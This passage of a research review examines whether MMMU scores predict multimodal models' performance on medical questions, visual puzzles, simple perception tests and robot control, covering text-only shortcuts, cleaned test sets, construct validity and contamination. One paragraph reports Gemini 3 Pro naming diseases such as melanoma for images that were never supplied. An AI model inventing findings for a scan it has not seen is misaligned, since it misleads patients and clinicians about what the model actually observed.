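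Wang and colleagues also tested particular cues by rewriting answer options. In 306 questions where the right answer was the longest, they lengthened one or two wrong answers and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and the models chose the lengthened answers 9.5 points more often. None of these questions came from MMMU, where the right answer is the single longest option in only 15% of the health questions. Rewriting options also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in questions where wrong answers had conspicuous words such as "always" or "only", and by 4.8 points in questions where the right answer stood out by mentioning a location or direction.

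Wrong answer options can help a model find the right one even when the question itself contains no clues. Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 37.7% of them right without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong answers with answers from other questions, its score fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the original sets of options, since many of these questions are publicly available online.

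### Whether the order changes on cleaned tests

If shortcuts determine the ranking, removing the questions that allow them should change it. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to do this. Testers first give the questions, without their images, to every model they want to compare. They remove every question that at least one model got right, then compare the models on the remaining questions with images. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard any remaining questions it can answer, but Asadi and colleagues skipped this optional step.

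| Model | MMMU-Pro, full → cleaned | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Questions left | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |

Gemini 3 Pro stays first on all three tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but the gaps between them there are 1 and 2 points, with standard errors of about 3, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

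GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on MMMU-Pro, but the lead disappeared when questions that at least one of the three models could answer from the text alone were removed. This change is harder to attribute to chance. If the same runs produced both sets of scores, GPT-5.1 led by 11 points on the removed questions and trailed by 1 point on the others, a difference of more than three standard errors.

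B-Clean removes lucky guesses along with real shortcuts. Suppose that every question on a four-option test needs the image, and three models guess independently. The chance that all three get a question wrong is 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove 58% of the test even though every question is sound. With ten models, it would remove 94%.

For the same reason, each cleaned set depends on the models in the comparison. If testers add a fourth model, they have to remove more questions, and the order of the first three could change. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against comparing scores on a cleaned set with the scores of models that weren't used to clean it. On MicroVQA, the cleaned scores are all close to the 20% that guessing earns, so they are weak evidence of which model is better at reading microscope images.

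Wang and colleagues built a cleaned set, also called MedQA-MM, from 1,000 questions in three of their six sources. Without images, models score 5.2% on it. That is far below the guessing rate, which suggests that the selection favoured questions with tempting wrong answers, as in the Korean exam that Lee and colleagues filtered. With images, models still score only 26.6%. When medical experts examined 70 of the models' errors, they attributed 29 to problems with the question or the data and 15 to misreading the image. A low score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a model reads images poorly.

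Yuan and colleagues tested far more models, 27 in all, and used a gentler filter. They counted a multiple-choice question as answerable without the image only if the five models they used for filtering got it right more than half the time from the text alone. The 27 models kept almost the same order after filtering (ρ = 0.98), and most of the changes were among models with similar initial scores. GPT-5 scored within half a point of three other models on the full pool and fell behind all three on the cleaned set.

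MMMU still predicts scores on other visual tests after most of the questions answerable from text alone are removed. In a new calculation from their results for 27 models, scores on the remaining MMMU and MMMU-Pro questions correlate at 0.94 with scores on the cleaned medical questions and at 0.79 with scores on the spatial ones. Shared shortcuts can't be the main reason for correlations this high, though the filter left in some questions that text-only models sometimes get right. The prediction is still imprecise for models with similar MMMU scores. Five models score between 53 and 55% on the MMMU questions, but between 35 and 43% on the medical ones.

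### When using the text is legitimate

One objection is that a good model should use the text, just as radiologists look at the patient's history as well as the scan. Wang and colleagues accept this. They count a clue as a shortcut only if it lets the model bypass the skill that the score is supposed to measure, so the same fact can be fair in one question and a shortcut in another.

The reply holds if the same text will be available in practice and is as informative there as on the test. A patient's age and symptoms usually meet that condition, but the length of the right answer doesn't, because scans in hospital don't come with answer options. Using general medical knowledge is also fair, and MMMU was meant to test knowledge. Some background details have little effect on accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed or neutralised facts such as the patient's occupation, ethnicity or travel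 in 302 questions, the average accuracy of each model family changed by less than 1.5 points.

A model that uses the text must still change its answer when the image supports a different one. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it followed the new image only about half the time, although some of the new images may have been harder to read. The reply also doesn't justify inventing a scan. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose heart traces, skin photos and other images that were missing, 200 times for each type. It named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis.

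Strength in text on MMMU should carry over to a domain set whose questions come with long case histories, but much less to one that gives a bare scan and asks what it shows. Testers can check how much a domain set depends on its images by running several models on it without them. On the 960 questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60% without the image and 57 to 94% with it, so most of the differences between models must come from how well they use the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models fell to between 1 and 9% without images, and models score close to chance on MMBU's closed questions. Knowledge alone won't earn a good score on tests like these, so a high MMMU score helps predict results only as far as the model's ability to read images carries over.

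## Puzzles, simple perception and robot control

MMMU and questions about Korean law or bone marrow samples all test subject knowledge, so scores on them could correlate simply because some models know more than others. Completing a pattern, counting eggs in a tray and moving a robot arm require much less of that knowledge. If MMMU scores still predict scores on tasks like these, both must depend on something other than knowledge of college subjects.

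### How much knowledge MMMU needs

Song, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *VISUALPUZZLES*, collected 1,168 puzzles that people can solve from the picture, the question and common sense. They translated about a fifth of them from the logic section of China's civil service exam and took the rest from textbooks, websites and older benchmarks. Each has four answer options. There are five types:

- algorithmic: follow a procedure, such as finding how many more triangles than squares a figure contains
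- analogical: see how two things are related and find another pair related in the same way
- deductive: draw a conclusion from given premises
- inductive: find the rule behind a pattern
- spatial: rotate or rearrange shapes in the mind

To check that the puzzles need little knowledge, Song and colleagues took 50 random questions from MMMU and 50 from VisualPuzzles. GPT-4o listed the facts and concepts each one needed and turned them into short knowledge questions, which two people then corrected. MMMU questions averaged 3.9 knowledge questions each, and puzzles averaged 1.1. For example, one knowledge question for MMMU asks for an explanation of arbitrage pricing theory, a model from finance, while one for VisualPuzzles asks what "distance" means in geometry.

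They then tested the models on these checklists. Many models answered over 90% of the checklist items for VisualPuzzles correctly, but most answered less than 60% of those for MMMU correctly. Missing knowledge therefore lowers many models' scores on MMMU but hardly any models' scores on VisualPuzzles.

Song and colleagues also correlate the share of checklist items a model gets right ("knowledge accuracy") with its ordinary score on the same benchmark ("reasoning accuracy"). Across a set of open models, the correlation is 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. Models that know more of the required facts therefore usually score higher on MMMU, while the link is weaker on VisualPuzzles. Each correlation is calculated within one benchmark, so neither compares models' MMMU scores with their VisualPuzzles scores.

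The 0.4 correlation is less informative than it looks. If most models know over 90% of the items, there is little variation in knowledge to correlate with anything. Much of that variation is also noise, because the VisualPuzzles checklist has only about 55 items, which gives a knowledge accuracy of 95% a standard error of about 3 points. The 0.8 correlation may partly reflect general strength, since larger models tend both to know more and to reason better. A more direct test would be to give the models the missing facts and measure how much their MMMU scores rise.

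### MMMU scores and puzzle scores

Models rank in nearly the same order on MMMU and VisualPuzzles. A new calculation from the 27 entries in Song and colleagues' comparison table gives a rank correlation of 0.95 and a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Puzzle scores rise by about half a point for each point on MMMU and are typically 3.7 points from the trend line. Song and colleagues conclude that "strong performance on knowledge-heavy benchmarks does not transfer well," which holds for the size of the scores, though not for the ranking. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU but 51.8% on the puzzles, and every model tested scored below the median person's 75%.

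Some models still change places:

| Model | MMMU | Rank | VisualPuzzles | Rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2 | 11 | 45.4 | 4 | +7.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.1 | 21 | 31.3 | 15 | +3.4 |
| QvQ-72B | 70.3 | 5 | 37.9 | 9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 9 (tied) | 32.1 | 13 | −7.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro trails QvQ-72B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, by 8 points on MMMU but leads it by 7.5 on the puzzles. Both gaps are more than three standard errors. Some of Gemini's residual may come from mismatched versions, because the MMMU score used here, 62.2%, is from the May 2024 version, and the August version scored 65.8%. Using the later score would shrink the residual by almost 2 points.

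Qwen2-VL-2B's rise in rank is doubtful. Song and colleagues tried two prompts on each model and kept the better result. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 31.3% when asked for a direct answer and 26.0% when asked to reason step by step, and the second score is about the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the weaker models scored so close to 25% that their order on the puzzles means little.

Among the stronger models, the six entries that score between 68 and 72% on MMMU range from 37.9% to 48.3% on VisualPuzzles. The rank correlation between their scores on the two benchmarks is only about 0.5, so models with similar MMMU scores are again much harder to order.

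### Larger models and longer reasoning

On MMMU, larger models generally know more and score higher. Song and colleagues see no clear trend with size on VisualPuzzles, but their comparison mixes families. Within a family, size usually helps on both tests:

| Family | Smallest and largest, billions of parameters | Gain on MMMU | Gain on VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 and 72 | +17.1 | +11.1 |
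| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 and 90 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 and 72 | +25.4 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2-VL (Instruct) | 2 and 72 | +23.4 | +3.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 and 34 | +16.5 | +2.4 |
| Cambrian | 8 and 13 | −2.7 | −1.1 |

The gains on the puzzles are smaller, partly because many of these models barely beat guessing. But scores on both tests move in the same direction in every row, including the one where the larger model did worse.

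In early 2025, longer reasoning seemed to help on MMMU but not on the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode raised its MMMU score from 71.8% to 75.0% but left its puzzle score at 48%. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45.0% of the puzzles right without thinking and 42.2% with it. Song and colleagues found that Claude tried alternatives and rechecked earlier steps more often on the puzzles, but that doing so correlated with right answers only on MMMU. On MMMU, Claude usually started from the answer options and eliminated the unlikely ones, while on the puzzles it usually worked out an answer first.

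Later models changed this picture. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives both scores for eight models, each with extended reasoning and with little or none. Extended reasoning raised the puzzle score in seven of the eight cases, by 4.0 points on average, against 3.8 points on MMMU. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 3.6 points on the puzzles. (For the Qwen models, the two settings are separately trained versions, and their training included visual puzzles.)

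Across the eight models with reasoning on, the rank correlation between MMMU and VisualPuzzles is 0.76. This is lower than 0.95, as expected when the MMMU scores span only 8 points. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 have similar MMMU scores (79.0% and 78.4%), but GPT-5 mini scores 59.3% on VisualPuzzles and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 48.8%.

The gap between two newer models is even larger. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) wrote and adapted 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and some with everyday objects. On the abstract ones, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0%. In Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table, Opus 5 is 1 point ahead. Different reasoning settings could account for part of the 24-point gap, but someone choosing a model for abstract puzzles could not have predicted it from MMMU-Pro scores.

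Puzzles also mix reasoning with perception. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked models to describe 209 of the everyday-object puzzles before solving them. When the description was correct, the strongest models still answered incorrectly about 9 to 12% of the time. The other errors followed descriptions that the grader had marked as faulty. Tasks that need almost no reasoning are therefore a useful comparison.

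### Things people see at a glance

*HumanSightBench*, published in November 2026, consists of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The questions involve tasks such as reading text, following lines, comparing colours and recognising mirror images, and have no answer options. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) required each question to be clear, to have a single answer, and to be answerable from the image but not from the text alone. Three adults, working independently, also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds.

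Knowledge can even make a model misread an image. In one cartoon, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four models, with three tries each, all read it as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout.

The scores are pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right:

pass@3 = 100 × (questions with at least one right answer in three) / (all questions)

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Fine discrimination | Reading text | Shapes and charts |
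|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6 | 31.7 | 83.4 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9 | 31.1 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 73.1 |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4 | 31.1 | 67.4 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2 | 19.5 | 40.9 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2 | 17.7 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2 | 11.6 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 32.4 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 39.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 26.7 | 23.1 |

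These scores are generous because pass@3 counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. Astra's single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 22%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 66%, if it got them right every time.

Astra's scores range from 31.7% on grounding, which here is mostly counting, to 83.4% on telling apart things that look nearly the same. Its overall lead over Qwen-3.8-Max is within sampling error, and which model does better depends on the task. Qwen is almost 5 points ahead at reading text, while Astra is more than 21 points ahead at telling similar things apart. No model scores above 27.5% on counting. Some of the counting questions may not be easy for people either, since the answer to one published example is 106 rings, which would be hard to count within the 60-second limit.

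Only two of the eight models have known MMMU-Pro scores, so a proper comparison with HumanSightBench isn't possible yet. GPT-5.6 Sol has 88.8% in Vals AI's table, and Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking has 69.3% in its developers' report. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores higher than Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking on HumanSightBench, but two benchmarks would rank two models in the same order half the time by chance, and the two MMMU-Pro scores come from different testers.

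GPT-5.6 Sol's sixth place is still hard to reconcile with its MMMU-Pro score. For the two tests to agree, the open model Kimi K2.6 would have to score above 88.8% on MMMU-Pro, which would put it near the top of Vals AI's last table. However, the way the test was built and run may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model recognised 19.6% of individual characters, the lowest result of the eight, possibly because of how the images reached it. Su and colleagues resized the images for some models and not for others. They also removed questions that were too easy for a set of models they did not name. If GPT-5.6 Sol was in that set, the filtering lowered its score, as it did for the filter models on KMMMU.

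An earlier perception test has more overlap with MMMU. Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *The Percept-V Challenge*, used a program to draw 6,000 images of simple shapes for 30 tasks, such as counting circles, sorting lines by length and solving mazes. The table compares four of the eight models they tested, using MMMU scores from the Qwen report and from Song and colleagues:

| Model | MMMU | Percept-V |
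|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 | 18.1 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The first two MMMU scores come from runs with extended reasoning, and GPT-5 mini drops below GPT-4o on MMMU when it barely reasons, so the match depends partly on the reasoning settings. Still, MMMU scores seem to predict the models' broad order even on tasks with no subject matter.

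Training can easily break that relationship. Ghosh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 60,000 more images of the same 30 kinds, and its score rose from 18.1% to 84.3%. The best model without this training, Gemma-4-31B, scored 66.9%. On two other perception tests, which use real images, the trained model gained 3.6 points on one and lost 0.3 on the other. Its 84.3% is far above what MMMU would predict, but the gap reflects practice on these tasks more than better perception.

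### Turning models into robot controllers

Robot developers often build a controller out of a vision-language model, hoping that its understanding of images and instructions will carry over. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested whether better models make better controllers. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who measured redundancy between benchmarks.) They converted nine open models by the same procedure:

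1. Give the model one camera image, an instruction such as "pick up cube", and an extra token whose content it learns during training.
2. Pass the model's final representation of that token to a small network, which turns it into the next few movements of the arm and gripper. The added parts make up less than 1% of the parameters.
3. Train the whole model to imitate recorded demonstrations, with the same training settings for every model.
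4. Run it in a simulator and count the tasks it completes.

The robot tests used three simulated benchmarks. Calvin gives the robot 1,000 sequences of five tasks in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. SimplerEnv has four tasks, such as putting one cube on another, with 24 trials each. Libero-10 has ten longer tasks with 50 trials each.

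| Original model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

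Zhang and colleagues used the average of the developers' published scores on 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, as the predictor for the six Qwen models. The other three models are not general-purpose and lack most of those scores. For the two PaliGemma models the researchers used four benchmarks, and for KosMos-2 only one, which tests whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes. They then reduced these three models' scores to reflect their narrower abilities, so the horizontal positions of a third of the points partly depend on judgement.

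General capability correlates with Calvin scores at 0.84 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.97), with SimplerEnv scores at −0.36 (−0.83 to 0.40) and with Libero scores at −0.19 (−0.76 to 0.54). Zhang and colleagues conclude that general capability is a poor predictor of robot control. With only nine models, however, the SimplerEnv and Libero intervals are wide enough to include no correlation or a modest one in either direction.

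The high Calvin correlation comes mainly from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three. Among the Qwen models, the smallest came first and the largest second. The gap's size on the horizontal axis also depends on how much Zhang and colleagues reduced the other three models' scores, and they don't state the amount.

KosMos-2's results differ most clearly from what general capability would suggest. It has the fewest parameters of the nine models and comes last on Calvin, but first on SimplerEnv and second on Libero. Its SimplerEnv lead depends on one task, stacking cubes, which it completed in 7 of 24 trials. PaliGemma 1 completed it once, and the other seven models never did. Without that task, KosMos-2 would rank fifth. On SimplerEnv, the PaliGemma models also do better than their general scores suggest, and the largest Qwen model comes last.

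On Libero, Qwen3-VL-2B is the other exception. It and KosMos-2 score about 55%, while the remaining seven models score between 43% and 47%. With 500 trials each, those seven are too close to tell apart, so no predictor could have ranked them reliably.

The benchmarks also scored the nine original models, while the simulators scored retrained versions. The original training still mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 3.86 on Calvin after retraining, but only 1.38 when Zhang and colleagues trained it from random starting values instead. Keeping the part that processes images fixed during retraining lowered its score to 2.86. A controller's success therefore depends partly on how well the original model adapts, which question-and-answer benchmarks don't measure.

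Even training on robot-related questions didn't help. Zhang and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on pointing, judging distances, planning and similar skills. One of them improved by 60% on its own question set, but all seven did slightly worse than the original model on Calvin, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks.

### Distance from the exam

VisualPuzzles keeps MMMU's format of a picture, a question and answer options, but requires much less subject knowledge. HumanSightBench also removes the answer options and requires much less reasoning. The robot benchmarks require a movement instead of an answer, and models need retraining before they can attempt these tasks.

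These results don't establish that prediction gets worse from puzzles to simple perception to robot control. HumanSightBench has too few models with MMMU-Pro scores to judge whether their order holds, and the four models compared on Percept-V keep their order. The correlation for Calvin (0.84) is close to the one for VisualPuzzles (0.89). The two can't be ranked because they come from different models and predictors, and the wide range of MMMU scores (31% to 78%) raises the VisualPuzzles figure.

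Calvin and SimplerEnv make a fairer comparison. Both are simulated robot tasks, equally unlike a college exam, and Zhang and colleagues tested the same nine models on both, using the same predictor. One correlation is 0.84 and the other is −0.36, so how much the tasks differ from MMMU in format and content can't explain the gap.

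## What an off-trend model says about the validity of either test

In the robot study, KosMos-2 came last of nine models on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. A model can score far from what its general ability would predict even when both tests measure it correctly, though people often blame the tests for such results and are sometimes right. Models can also fall exactly on the trend line when both tests are bad.

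### Two checks from psychology

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether a test measures what its makers intend. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They recommended measuring several abilities by several methods, because scores can also correlate when tests share a method. For example, skill at eliminating options raises a model's scores on multiple-choice tests of both anatomy and history.

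Models rank in nearly the same order on MMMU's medical questions as on two other medical exams, so the questions pass the convergent check. Their rank correlation with OmniMedVQA, whose questions are mostly about what a scan shows, was 0.04. This is good evidence of discriminant validity if the two tests are meant to measure different things, but a failed convergent check if both are meant to measure "medical ability".

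A low correlation can also come from noisy scores. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the highest one that the two tests' reliabilities allow. If two tests correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, that maximum is 0.67 and the corrected correlation is 0.89, so the tests may measure nearly the same thing.

The discriminant check is harder to apply to AI models than to people, because large models beat small ones at almost everything. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor researchers extract from benchmark scores is often just a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several abilities, which then influence the scores. It predicted scores on unseen text benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error. A high correlation between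 MMMU and a puzzle test is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same ability, unless it persists among models of similar size.

Most benchmark makers don't report such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

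### From a residual to a faulty test

The argument against the tests usually runs like this:

1. A model's domain score is far from the trend line.
2. The gap is larger than sampling error and the usual scatter explain.
3. Therefore at least one of the two tests mismeasures the model.

The conclusion needs another premise, that a correctly measured model would be on the line. To see why this can fail, split the e of the one-factor formula into three parts:

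score = a + b × g + s + m + n

where s is special skill, m is the error from a fault in the test, and n is noise, all measured relative to the average model. If β is the slope of the trend line (b₂/b₁), general ability g cancels out and

residual = (s₂ − βs₁) + (m₂ − βm₁) + (n₂ − βn₁)

The second premise rules out only noise, so the argument works only if the difference in special skills is zero, which it often isn't. Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B is far above the trend line on questions about Japanese culture, most likely because its developers trained it for Japanese, so both of its scores can be accurate.

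Even the second premise needs care when someone picks out the most extreme of many models. By chance alone, the probability that at least one of ten models falls outside its 95% range is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A perfect trend line doesn't establish validity either. If both tests have the same fault, m₂ can equal βm₁ for every model, so the errors cancel. This can happen when both tests contain shortcuts that let models answer without the image.

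A fault that affects all models equally also doesn't show up in the residuals. Suppose that a random 10% of the answers in a domain set's key are wrong, and no model ever gives those wrong answers. Every score is then 0.9 times what it should be. The line becomes less steep, but R² doesn't change. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 76.5%, so a hospital that requires 80% accuracy would reject it.

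### Rival causes and how to test them

| Possible cause | Test | Example | Score at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the runs and add questions | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on the cleaned MMMU-Pro | Either |
| Input or answer format | Ask the same questions in another format | VILA-1.5-40B, which did far worse on screenshots | Domain, unless the job uses that format |
| Contamination of the general benchmark | Write fresh questions by the same recipe | MMBench-Live, for which Liu and colleagues did this | General |
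| Training for the domain | Compare the model with its base model, including on unfamiliar questions | Lingshu, which improved on older medical tests but not on MMBU | Domain, if the gain doesn't carry over |
| Missing local knowledge | Compare local and non-local questions of equal difficulty and format | Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct on Korean business questions | Neither |
| Filtering against a model's relatives | Use a random sample of the unfiltered questions | Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, last on KMMMU-Adv | Domain |
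| Refusals and parsing failures | Count unusable answers and re-mark a sample by hand | Gemini 3 Pro at about 30% on Japanese civil service questions | Whichever test has the failures |

Unusable answers are worth checking first, because counting them requires no new questions and they can distort all the other tests. Bean and colleagues also recommend allowing retries and separately testing whether a model can follow the required answer format.

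Several causes can act at once, so testers should recalculate the residual after correcting each one. They should apply the same corrections to every model, including those on the trend line. If they re-mark only the answers of a model that scored lower than expected, its score can only rise relative to the others.

### GSM1k

The classic fresh-question test of language models is about school arithmetic. GSM8k, a set of word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, had become a standard measure of mathematical reasoning, and by 2024 the best models scored above 95%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wanted to know how much of this was memorisation. (They are a different group from those behind the redundancy and robot studies.) They paid people to write a new version, GSM1k, as follows:

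1. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model.
2. Reviewers checked the problem, and someone else solved it without seeing the answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem.
3. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these and a final quality check. The team then dropped 170 more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

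This left 1,205 problems. The whole project cost about $180,000.

A new test is only informative if it is as hard as the old one, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two with human annotators. Shown four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems may be slightly easier. A third check, using models released before GSM8k, is much weaker. GPT-2 XL, for example, scored 0.9% on the old problems and 0.7% on the new ones, and scores that low can't be used to compare difficulty.

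| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 |

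The 63 models in the full results dropped by 2.1 points on average. Seventeen fell by more than 1.96 standard errors, while chance alone would produce one or two drops that large. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost less than a point.

Drops of this size can change a buyer's choice. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8k and trailed it by 7 on GSM1k. But the old scores did reflect some ability. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as the much larger Llama 2 70B.

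The strongest models may have held up because their developers removed the test questions from the training data, or because the models had become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Most of Mistral's smaller models showed a drop but Mistral Large did not, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for only its largest model.

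To look for memorisation directly, they measured how likely each model was to produce the GSM8k questions word for word:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token (a word or piece of a word), p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but a fairly low value. Llemma, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8k problems, had a high value but hardly any drop. Contamination doesn't always inflate a score, and other practices can, such as training on similar problems or releasing whichever version did best on the benchmark.

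Later studies of text benchmarks also found contamination. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from that year's competitions and confirmed contamination in older mathematics benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that 13.8% of a sample from MMLU, a text exam with 57 subjects, was contaminated. Six models scored 7 points lower on average when the questions referred to things indirectly. That drop is weaker evidence of contamination than the GSM1k result, because indirect questions may simply be harder.

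### Fresh questions with images

National exams provide new questions every year, often with diagrams. In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) collected 1,460 questions in English and Hindi from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering schools. They compared 16 models on the 2019–2024 exams, which could have been in the training data, and on the May 2025 exam.

GPT-5 fell by 5.3 points on the 2025 questions, OpenAI's o3 by 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.3, while most open models stayed level or gained a little. Mukherjee and Ghosh call any contamination modest, but also take the pattern to mean that closed models memorised more. A trend line fitted to their results doesn't support that reading:

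2025 score = 0.92 × earlier score + 1.7

R² is 0.99, and all three closed models are within half a point of the line. Stronger models lost more, as they would if the 2025 paper were somewhat harder. Many of the open models scored close to random guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Random guessing scored 1 point higher on the 2025 paper. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, is furthest from the line. It lost 8.1 points, 5.7 more than the line predicts.

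Even Maverick's drop could be chance. The 2025 set has 95 questions, each in two languages, for a total of 190. The standard error of Maverick's drop is about 4 points if all 190 are independent and 5.5 if the model always gets both versions of a question right or both wrong. Mukherjee and Ghosh also had no checks like GSM1k's that the old and new questions were equally hard.

We can try several of the tests on one pair of models from the same study. InternVL3-78B and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same MMMU score, but Maverick does far better on JEE Advanced.

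| Test | InternVL3-78B | Llama 4 Maverick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 72.2 | 73.4 | 1.2 |
| JEE 2019–2024 | 22.0 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| JEE 2025 | 23.6 | 43.8 | 20.2 |
| JEE, English | 29.2 | 55.7 | 26.5 |
| JEE, Hindi | 15.2 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| JEE 2025, transcribed as text | 28.4 | 40.5 | 12.1 |

(The paper labels the language results as 2025 scores, but their averages match the full exam.)

Question format may explain more of InternVL's deficit against Maverick than poor Hindi or memorisation of old JEE papers. The models normally received each question as a screenshot, and the gap shrank to 12 points when they got a transcription instead. Poor Hindi isn't the main cause, because Maverick leads by 26.5 points in English, and memorisation isn't either, because a 20-point gap remains on the new JEE paper. The 12-point gap that remains with transcriptions is about two standard errors. It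 could reflect a real difference in scientific reasoning, or InternVL's MMMU score could be inflated. Testing for inflation would take fresh MMMU questions, not fresh JEE ones.

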